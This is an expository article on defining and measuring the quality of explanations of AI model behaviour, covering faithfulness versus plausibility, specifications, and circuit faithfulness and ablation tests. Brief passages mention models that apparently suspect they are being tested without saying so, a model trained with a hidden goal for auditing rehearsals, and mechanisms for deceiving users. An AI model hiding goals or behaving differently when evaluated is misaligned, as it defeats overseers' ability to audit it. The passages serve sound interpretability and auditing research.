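# Defining and measuring the quality of explanations of AI model behaviour

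## What an explanation of a model is, and why its quality is hard to check

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why AI models behave as they do. It is needed because developers design only the training process that produces a model's capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. An explanation of a model is a statement, or a formal object such as a mathematical argument, that gives the reason for the model's behaviour on some set of inputs. The law sometimes requires an explanation. For example, a lender in the United States that rejects a loan application must state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that when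 a model made the decision, those reasons must reflect the actual basis for the model's decision.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A large language model has billions of them. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. At each layer, and at each position in the text, the model computes a list of activations that feeds into the next step. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and activation, but nobody can tell what a list of activations stands for just by looking at it.

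One way to find out what part of a network does is ablation, in which a researcher replaces part of the internal signal with zeros, an average, or values from another input, and looks at what changes. Researchers usually call this last kind of replacement patching. In a small example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves its activations, and inserts some of them while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the replaced part carried information about the country. A researcher can't learn anything from this test about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

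### A wrong answer about a short function

Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, makes a small mistake that shows what explaining a model involves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found it with CHIVE, an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour and tests edits to the prompt (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026). The prompt asked Gemma to explain a 50-line animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down, and adds min. The fraction can be 0 but is always less than 1, so for randomNum(10, 2) the rounded product runs from 0 to 9 and the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 sampled responses.

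The proposed explanation is that the parameter names mislead Gemma, which treats "max" as an upper limit although the code uses it as a multiplier. This explanation is testable because, if it is right, renaming the parameters should remove the error even though the code still does exactly the same thing. When Karvonen and colleagues changed max and min to a and b, wrong answers fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The a/b edit is probably the better evidence, since "multiplier" and "offset" describe what the code does and might correct the error even if it had another cause.

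Three results would have counted against the explanation. If the error had survived the renaming at close to its old rate, the explanation would have been refuted. If "upper" and "lower" had made no difference, it would have applied only to two particular words. And if the error had also vanished after an irrelevant edit, such as a change to a comment elsewhere in the script, the likelier conclusion would have been that the behaviour is fragile and the names have no special role. Karvonen and colleagues found behaviours this fragile, such as a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt, and tried to filter them out of their evaluation.

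### The forms an explanation can take

The claim about parameter names covers only Gemma's inputs and outputs. Other explanations describe the computation between them. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a sparse graph whose nodes are computing units and whose edges are the paths between them. A circuit for Gemma's error would identify the components that carry the word "max" to the point where Gemma states the top of the range. Researchers could then test whether those components matter by ablating them.

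Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. The features have no names, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a label for what they seem to have in common. This label is the explanation, and it remains a guess until someone tests it.

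A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces prose without using a dictionary. It is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in this objective forces the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by first training both models on summaries and by penalising drift.

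The easiest explanation to obtain is the model's own. Bhan and colleagues distinguish a chain of thought, which a model writes before its answer, from a self-explanation, which it writes afterwards to justify the answer. Either can look logical and still fail to match the process that produced the answer. For example, anyone could ask Gemma why it wrote "2 to 9" and get a fluent paragraph, with no guarantee that it describes how Gemma produced that answer.

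Formal estimates differ from all of these because no person needs to understand them. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can read and turn into a number, such as how often a model will produce a certain kind of output. Its *Competing with sampling* allows such an explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a human. The number is a mechanistic estimate if it follows from the network's weights and structure, without generalising from sampled runs. Such an estimate can be very crude. The center's *AlgZoo* gives the example of a model that must choose among ten numbers, whose accuracy one can put at 10% before any analysis. An estimate can also be good. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a simple layered network without running it, and for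 wide networks this is more accurate than sampling. Those networks have random, untrained weights, and deriving Gemma's 26 errors in 30 would be much harder.

### Why a convincing explanation can be false

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. (In circuit research, the word also refers to a score for how well the circuit alone reproduces the output.) Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate text generator is trained on explanations that people wrote. Such a generator will learn to write convincing explanations, but nothing ensures that they reflect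 how the model reached its decision.

They worry most about explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness. For example, a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation attached. The judge can discount an obviously bad explanation, but will take a convincing false one for the model's reasoning and may act on it.

Testing whether explanations help people do their jobs does not solve this problem, because a false explanation can also help. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case that shows this. A heat map is supposed to highlight the words that drove the model's answer, but it highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the maps that look better, so they rely on the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, and their performance improves. The system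 is useful even though its highlights are random and give a false account of the model's reasons.

They also reject human ratings of faithfulness, arguing that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. This seems right for ratings of how good an explanation looks. It does not rule out a test in which people use the explanation to predict what the model will do on a new input, since running the model shows whether they were right, regardless of their opinion of the explanation.

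Actual methods fail in the way Jacovi and Goldberg feared. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators interpreted directions in the activation space of BERT, an older language model, by reading the texts that activated each direction most strongly. The annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection the texts came from. NLAs have a similar problem called confabulation, in which an explanation contains a verifiably false claim that reads like a report. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, an NLA may produce a false claim that the passage mentions a specific king of that dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually get the theme right but the specifics wrong. Usefulness and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking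 Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that under standard NLA training, explanations become more useful for predicting behaviour while gaining more unsupported details.

In the randomNum case, the error nearly disappeared after the renaming, even though the arithmetic was the same. This is evidence against another plausible explanation, that Gemma cannot follow the arithmetic of rounding down a random fraction.

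### No answer key

The rename test is a good one, but it leaves the cause open. A more familiar random-number function multiplies the fraction by max minus min, and with 10 and 2 it returns exactly 2 to 9. Gemma may treat "max" as a limit, or the names may call up the familiar function, so that Gemma reports that function's range without working through the given code. Under either account, renaming the variables to a and b should remove the error. Telling the two accounts apart would take another edit, such as keeping max and min in a function whose body looks nothing like the familiar one. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat their explanations as ground truth. They expect many to be partly incorrect or to miss an important driver, and they take their evaluation labels only from the measured effects of the edits.

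The same problem arises inside the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish, with training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". It could be labelled a doctor detector or a male detector, and both labels fit every example in the training data. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it detects men, the model is expressing a gender it already has. Distinguishing between the two labels requires inputs unlike the training data.

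For some questions, there may be no input that would settle the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Anthropic's Claude models suspected a test without mentioning it. They could not observe the models' beliefs, so they checked how often the signs appeared on different inputs. The signs were more common on evaluation transcripts than on real traffic, and became less common when the test inputs were rewritten to be more realistic. This is decent evidence that the signs track something about tests, but it cannot confirm any single reading. Karvonen and colleagues argue that interpretability tools matter most when no other method can check the answer, and that the best available substitute is to evaluate the tools on similar questions that an experiment can answer. Failure on those questions is a bad sign for the harder cases, but success carries over only to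 the extent that the checkable causes resemble the uncheckable ones.

A score is a number meant to measure how well an explanation meets its purpose. Because the true cause of a model's output is usually unknown, scores rely on indirect tests instead of comparing the explanation with that cause, and different tests can disagree. Suppose a film review contains two phrases, either of which is enough for a model to call the review positive, and an explanation names only one of them. If we delete everything except that phrase, the output stays the same, so the explanation scores well. If we delete only that phrase, the explanation scores badly, because the other phrase keeps the output from changing. Shanklin and colleagues show that common scores of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

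The scores therefore need testing too, which requires cases where the correct answer is known. Researchers can build such a case by setting the weights of a toy network by hand, or by compiling a simple program into them. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit what a language model treats as true. In one version of the model, Berlin is the capital of France, and in the other, London is. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that cites Berlin is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A working score should rate that explanation higher for the first version. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven scores, and all of them often failed to beat a random baseline.

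### The order of the work

Someone who has to judge an explanation should start by writing a specification of which behaviour the explanation must cover, on which inputs, how precisely, and for what use. For randomNum, the behaviour is misstating the range. The inputs could be this one script or every function whose parameter names suggest limits, and the experiments above support the explanation much better for the one script than for all such functions. The next step is to choose a score, which here is the change in the error count after an edit.

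The next step is to test the score. Karvonen and colleagues counted errors by asking another language model a fixed yes-or-no question about each response, and a response that never mentions the range gets the same "no" as a correct one. Some of the fall from 26 to 1 could therefore in principle come from Gemma leaving out the range rather than getting it right. Reading the 29 responses would show whether this happened.

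A sound score does not establish that an explanation is useful. The test of usefulness is whether a person or program does better at the intended task with the explanation than without it, for instance at predicting which other scripts Gemma will misread. The heat-map example shows why this result should be kept separate from any judgement about faithfulness.

The last part is the failure cases, which are the inputs, models or settings where the explanation gives a wrong answer. Every explanation has some. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must differ from the model somewhere. A counterexample to perfect faithfulness is therefore easy to find and not very informative. They propose instead to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and region of inputs. With a and b as the parameter names, Gemma still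 made the error once in 30 tries. That is acceptable to someone writing advice on how to name parameters, but not to someone who needs Gemma never to misstate a range in a code review.

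## Writing down what the explanation must achieve

The specification for randomNum was easy to write because the explanation covered only Gemma's inputs and outputs. Claims about a model's internals are harder to specify. Suppose a team studies how a model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", and reports that "this circuit explains how the model picks the right name". The team could mean that the circuit's activations carry information about the names, that damaging the circuit changes the model's choice, or that the circuit contains every step from the prompt to the answer. An experiment that supports the weakest of these claims provides little evidence for the strongest.

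Researchers often don't specify what their explanation must achieve. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the experiments had established. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of claims. The lowest rung is for associations, for example that activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request. The middle rung is for interventions, for example that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung is for counterfactuals about a single case, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

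The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's immature vocabulary more than its experiments. They also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, since a researcher can rerun it through the same weights with one activation changed. It is much harder to show that no other part of the network could have done the same job.

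### What to decide in advance

A specification starts by describing the behaviour precisely enough that two people would measure it in the same way. In the names example, the behaviour could be whether the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, or the exact probability of each. A circuit might reproduce the preference but get the probabilities badly wrong.

Next, the specification lists the inputs the explanation must cover, including some that were not used to find it. Lee and colleagues mention an SAE feature for refusal that researchers had found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. A specification that covered only chats would have made this limit clear.

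How precise an explanation must be depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose a metric for precision. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a very exact explanation, while a rough one may be enough for steering a model. The drawback of extra precision is that an explanation that captures everything also captures noise.

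The writer must also decide whether to explain the model's behaviour or the computation behind it. "The model picks the name that has appeared only once" predicts the answer in the sentence about Anna and Tom and in any sentence built the same way. It explains the behaviour well but doesn't describe the network. A team that wants to understand the network needs an explanation that also predicts, for example, what happens when someone alters a particular activation.

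The remaining choices are who will use the explanation and for which decision. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, list audiences with different needs: a developer wants to know which training data or component to change, a clinician needs reasons in medical terms, and an auditor needs a summary of the whole system. If the user is an algorithm, the explanation doesn't need to be readable by people. Orgad and colleagues count a step as an action only if people would not have taken it without the explanation, so the specification should also name the source of information, easier to obtain, that those people would otherwise have used.

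*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts much of this into a formula. Its ingredients are a distribution of questions q about the network, a class of admissible explanations e (circuits, for instance), and a measure D of the error in an answer. The score of an explanation is then

L(e) = E[ D(a(q), e(q)) ],

where a(q) is the answer the network itself gives when someone runs the experiment, e(q) is the answer derived from the explanation, and E is the average over the questions. If even the best circuit has a large error, circuits are the wrong kind of explanation for these questions. If several incompatible circuits tie for the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them. Nothing in the formula stops people from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation, but once they have written the choice down, readers can see it.

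The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without correction for the number of tests, found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Interpretability methods can fail in a similar way. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a BERT model with random weights distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, although the BERT model had learned nothing. A specification therefore needs a baseline, such as a network with random weights, which is easy to create.

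### Four requirements for a mechanistic explanation

People who agree on all these choices can still disagree about what makes an explanation good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a demanding standard, accepting an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself and leaves out the software around it, such as the procedure that picks words from the network's probabilities or the tools a chatbot can call. An ontic explanation mentions only things that really exist. An appendix to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a pen that fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, which is a causal explanation but not an ontic one, because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation runs step by step from cause to effect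 without gaps. Explaining a cube's weight by its tungsten atoms mentions only real things but skips the steps. Correlations, purposes and general laws are also not enough on their own. A falsifiable explanation yields predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

These terms exclude a model's chain of thought, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi class as a system-level explanation, though they accept that it may be useful. An explanation restricted to one network may miss the cause of behaviour that arises from several AI agents working together.

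Their goal is explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful in this sense, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's activations there. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the model. For example, one program might double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two. Their outputs are always the same, but a description of the first program's steps would be wrong for the second.

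The definition makes sense only if the model contains something definite for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the ur-explanation, meaning the ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure. They argue that it exists by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted new facts successfully while being far from true. Neural networks also succeed on data they have never processed, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something real. Likewise, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at layer after layer, including after interventions, it would be a strange coincidence if it did not resemble the model's mechanism. They conclude that explanatory faithfulness is well defined and that each ur-explanation is unique.

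Success on new data is a reason to expect some structure, but not to expect that only one description fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) traces the assumption of a single explanation partly to a human preference for coherent stories, and reports a deliberate search for conflicting explanations that meet the same criteria. Someone who believes in one true algorithm can accept this and keep looking, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they still need evidence that singles it out.

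A complete list of a network's weights and arithmetic is perfectly faithful, because it reproduces every activation, but it doesn't help anyone understand the model. An explanation must therefore meet some requirement besides faithfulness, such as simplicity.

### Virtues for choosing between explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask which of two competing explanations one should prefer. As an example of this problem in practice, they cite two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory but apparently valid explanations of the same model. To choose between explanations, they propose a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, drawn from four accounts in the philosophy of science.

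In the Bayesian account, an explanation E is accurate if it gives a high probability, P(data | E), to what researchers observed. It is precise if it concentrates its predictions on few outcomes, and it has a prior probability given background knowledge. Log accuracy, log P(data | E), is the sum of two parts. The first, the sum of log P(x | E) over the single observations x, measures how well E accounts for each observation separately. The remainder measures how well E links the observations to one another, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call co-explanation.

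Five criteria for judging explanations come from the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Fruitfulness is accuracy on data that were not available when someone proposed the explanation, much like a score on a held-out test set. Simplicity has several measures, including the number of entities an explanation mentions and its length in bits, and these measures can rank explanations differently. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the usual measure is the number of active features. Researchers who used description length instead avoided dictionaries that needlessly split one feature into several.

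The physicist David Deutsch argues that an explanation must be hard to vary as well as falsifiable. In the framework, this means that E is at a local maximum of log P(data | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity, so no small edit improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity. SAEs may fail this test because a researcher can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear justification. On the nomological account, associated with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, explanations are better when they appeal to general laws, such as the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, but interpretability has few such laws.

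Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade several methods against this list. They rate circuit research high on accuracy but low on unification, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and rarely examine how circuits combine. They give the highest rating to compact proofs, which convert an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy, although nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models. These grades are their own judgements. The formulas are also harder to apply than they look, since a sentence such as "this component carries the name" does not assign a probability to any data. Incompatible circuits can remain tied even after researchers have selected for both faithfulness and small size, so the virtues do not always determine which explanation is better. The list seems most useful for deciding what to check once two explanations have passed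 the same tests.

### Prediction, usefulness and accurate estimates

A more modest view accepts an explanation if it predicts what the model does, even if it doesn't identify the one true mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view and treats explanations as simplified stand-ins for the network. The advantage is that researchers can get the correct answers by running the model, including for scores based on an observer's predictions, such as counterfactual simulatability. The weakness is that a shallow rule, such as the one about the name that appears only once, can predict well without describing any mechanism. That rule also gives no answer for a sentence in which two names each appear once. Questions about interventions make the test harder to pass, because a rule about words doesn't help predict what happens when a researcher patches the tenth layer.

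Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by the decisions it improves. An advantage of this standard is that researchers must compare interpretability methods with other methods, a step they often skip. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. When the real task lies in the future, researchers can rehearse it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a rehearsal in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and then had teams who did not know the goal try to discover it.

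The heat map that highlighted random words showed that a false explanation can be useful. Joshi and colleagues add that success in a rehearsal carries over to the real case only if the rehearsal could not be passed by methods that would fail there. In the hidden-goal exercise, for instance, the teams might succeed by picking up traces of the special training, which would be absent if a model had developed a goal on its own. This is a reason to vary the rehearsals but does not seem a reason to abandon them, since a tool that fails a rehearsal is unlikely to do better in the real case.

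The Alignment Research Center would judge an explanation by the accuracy of the estimate it yields, so the verdict does not depend on a reader's taste or skill. The approach is also attractive for outputs so rare that they may never appear in testing, although nobody can then measure their true frequency to check the estimate. An estimate can also be right by luck if two errors cancel, which is one reason why surprise accounting also counts an explanation's own unexplained assumptions against it. Even an accurate estimate may not help an engineer decide what to change to repair the model.

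### How researchers evaluate explanations in practice

The idea of fitting the evaluation to the purpose is not new. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, for example by asking lay participants to predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and calculates a substitute for quality, such as the number of features in an explanation. They considered this last level most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the kind of model or measure being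 used.

Work on functionally-grounded evaluation has since grown greatly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed only functionally-grounded metrics and found 362 relevant publications. It condensed their metrics into 41 groups and sorted these under seven qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Researchers still have no standard protocol and don't agree on which metrics to use. Some of this variety is reasonable, since explanations serve different purposes. But it also means that someone who hasn't specified what an explanation must achieve can easily find a metric on which their favoured explanation does well. They could, for example, use a plausibility metric to support a claim about faithfulness.

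Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can count as a form of model evaluation, alongside benchmark scores, only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim that no test could refute is useless for debugging, and one that changes from run to run cannot reveal a faulty mechanism. They graded four families of methods, and none met all three conditions. SAEs failed on reproducibility and got a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on concepts that experts have named, passed on falsifiability but failed on prediction. The grades come with little detail and cover whole families, so they are a poor guide to any single explanation. The conditions are more useful when applied to one written claim.

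### A specification that could fail

The claim about names can serve as an example. Circuit researchers know the task well from Wang and colleagues, who in 2023 described a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The scenario and numbers here are invented.

Suppose an email assistant sometimes addresses the wrong person, and its developers want to know whether to fix it by editing the circuit. The behaviour is the model's preference for the correct name, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the correct name's probability to the wrong name's. The inputs are 1,000 sentences with two names, one of which appears twice. Half the sentences follow patterns that the developers did not use to find the circuit. The correct name comes first in some sentences and second in others, so a circuit that just copies the first name cannot pass.

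The developers then write down three predictions, all for the new sentence patterns:

- When they replace all activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit prefers the same name as the full model in at least 95% of sentences, and its average preference is between 80% and 120% of the model's.
- When they replace the circuit's own activations instead, the model picks the correct name no more often than chance.
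- One component of the circuit supposedly carries the repeated name. When they patch in its activations from a sentence in which Anna is the repeated name, the model's answer switches from Anna to Tom in at least 80% of cases.

The developers compare the proposed circuit with 20 random circuits of the same size from the same model, and it must score better than all of them. A circuit no different from the random ones would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of scoring highest. Random circuits are easy to beat, so the developers also run their search on copies of the network with random weights. If it finds equally good circuits there, the high score is a product of the search. For the decision, the baseline is fine-tuning. Editing the circuit must prevent more wrong names than fine-tuning does at the same cost, without making the assistant worse at other things.

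Different failures would refute different parts of the claim. If the circuit works on the old sentence patterns but fails on the new ones, the developers can keep the claim only for the old ones. If the model still picks the correct name with the circuit disabled, the circuit is not necessary, and the developers must write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit", since several circuits can fit one behaviour. If the patch does not switch the answer, they are wrong about what that component carries, even if the circuit as a whole passes. If fine-tuning works better, the explanation may still be true, but the developers have no reason to use it for this repair.

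### Matching the test to the specification

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask whether tests of faithfulness fit the explanation's stated aim. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes claims that a model has some formal property, which mathematical analysis can refute, from claims that people can predict the model, which require a study with people to refute. The table extends this distinction to the kinds of specification discussed so far.

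| Subject of the specification | Suitable test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Information present in the activations | Train a simple classifier to read it off, then try new inputs | The same classifier on a network with random weights |
| Behaviour on new inputs | Have a person or another model predict the output from the explanation | Predictions without the explanation, or from a simple rule |
| Causal role of certain components | Ablate or patch them | Other components, equal in number |
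| Steps of the computation | Compare intermediate values with activations at each layer, also after interventions | Rival explanations with the same outputs |
| A decision someone has to make | Run a trial with the people who will make it | The best method that needs no interpretability |
| A numerical estimate | Compare it with the measured value | Random sampling with the same computing budget |

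A specification may need more than one row. The email developers, for example, need an explanation that passes both the test of causal role and the test of the decision.

Claims about absence, such as that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, fit none of these rows, because a test on any sample of inputs could miss the one that triggers the mechanism. A proof would settle the matter, but Orgad and colleagues describe verifying such claims as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public. For now, a specification can responsibly require at most a search for named mechanisms over named inputs, with a record of how often the same search finds deliberately planted mechanisms.

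## Testing a circuit by replacing the rest of the model

The email developers predicted that their circuit would still choose the right name after they replaced everything outside it. This kind of replacement is the standard test of a circuit. If the circuit contains what the model needs for the task, the output should stay roughly the same.

To run the test, a researcher chooses a task, collects prompts for it, and picks an output measure, m. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. A common choice for m is the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. This equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is the measure the developers used. The researcher then runs the model on each prompt, letting the circuit compute as usual while overwriting all other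 activations, and compares the average m with the full model's.

A model may lean towards the correct answer even when every component has been overwritten, so the score should subtract this starting point. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual formula:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated)).

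Suppose the average logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated, and 2.6 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2), or about 0.86. A circuit that matches the model on average scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that normally reduce the logit difference, and it can be negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

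Arora and colleagues also do the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. They put the resulting logit difference into the same formula and call the score completeness, although its ideal value is 0. If the rest of the model still gives a logit difference of 1.6, completeness is (1.6 − 0.2) / 2.8, or 0.5. Half of the model's preference then survives without the circuit, even though the circuit alone can produce 86% of it. The model must have some redundancy that the circuit does not include.

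A good circuit is also small. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to get near-perfect scores on both measures for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents".

### The indirect object identification circuit

The email developers' task, completing "Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna", is called indirect object identification because Anna is the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presents the GPT-2 small circuit for this task. Researchers still try out new tests on that circuit, although the model is tiny by current standards.

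The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that Tom appears twice. Others use this signal to turn the attention of later heads, called name movers, away from Tom. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each step, they patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names to see which heads mattered.

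The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it. The often-quoted figure of 87% is the ratio of the two scores, without first subtracting the fully ablated model's score from each. In the invented example above, omitting the subtraction barely matters, since 2.6 / 3.0 is 0.87. But if the fully ablated model had scored 1.5, the ratio would still be 0.87 while the normalised score would fall to 0.73. Percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

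Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all the name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. To show why this is a problem for faithfulness, they imagine a model with two identical, separate circuits, either of which can do the task. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, yet an explanation that mentions only one omits half of the mechanism.

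Their own completeness criterion is therefore more demanding than a single ablation. Write F(X) for the average logit difference when only the components in X compute normally, M for the full model, C for the circuit, and K for any set of components in C. The circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K. In other words, the same damage should have the same effect on the circuit and on the model. In the example with two identical circuits, let C be one of them and remove all of it. Nothing is left of C, but the model still works, so the difference is large. The normalised completeness score checks only this one case, in which K is the whole circuit.

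Checking every K is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the differences were small. They then searched for the most damaging subsets, adding one component at a time, and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. They acknowledge that their circuit, the best known in the field, failed this test, which was the hardest they ran.

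They also tested minimality, which means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each component v, there should be some set K such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Removing K first matters because a backup component can hide the contribution of v. Every component in the circuit passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The researcher also gets to choose K. Passing shows that a component matters in some damaged version of the circuit, which is weaker than showing that it matters in the intact model.

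Wang and colleagues also ran one test without ablation. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. When they added a sentence that did this, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence instead repeated the already repeated name, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

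*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned requirements like these into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary.

### What to put in place of the missing parts

The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a component always outputs about 2.5, later components may depend on that constant, and setting it to zero damages the model even if the component carries no information about the prompt.

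*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a clear case of this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Those values were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular city, even though the zeroing result looked like good evidence that they help the model recall capitals.

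Mean ablation preserves what stays constant across the prompts and removes what varies, so researchers must choose carefully which prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, because every sentence in the task itself contains a repeated name and averaging over those would have preserved that information.

Resampling replaces the component's activation with its activation on another prompt. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for this on the grounds that researchers who call a component unimportant mean that its output carries no relevant information about this particular prompt, and rarely that the output is unused. Resampling tests that claim directly. An average may be a value the component never produces, and using it removes variation that the rest of the model may need. However, resampling gives the model a mixture of signals from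 different prompts that would never occur in normal use.

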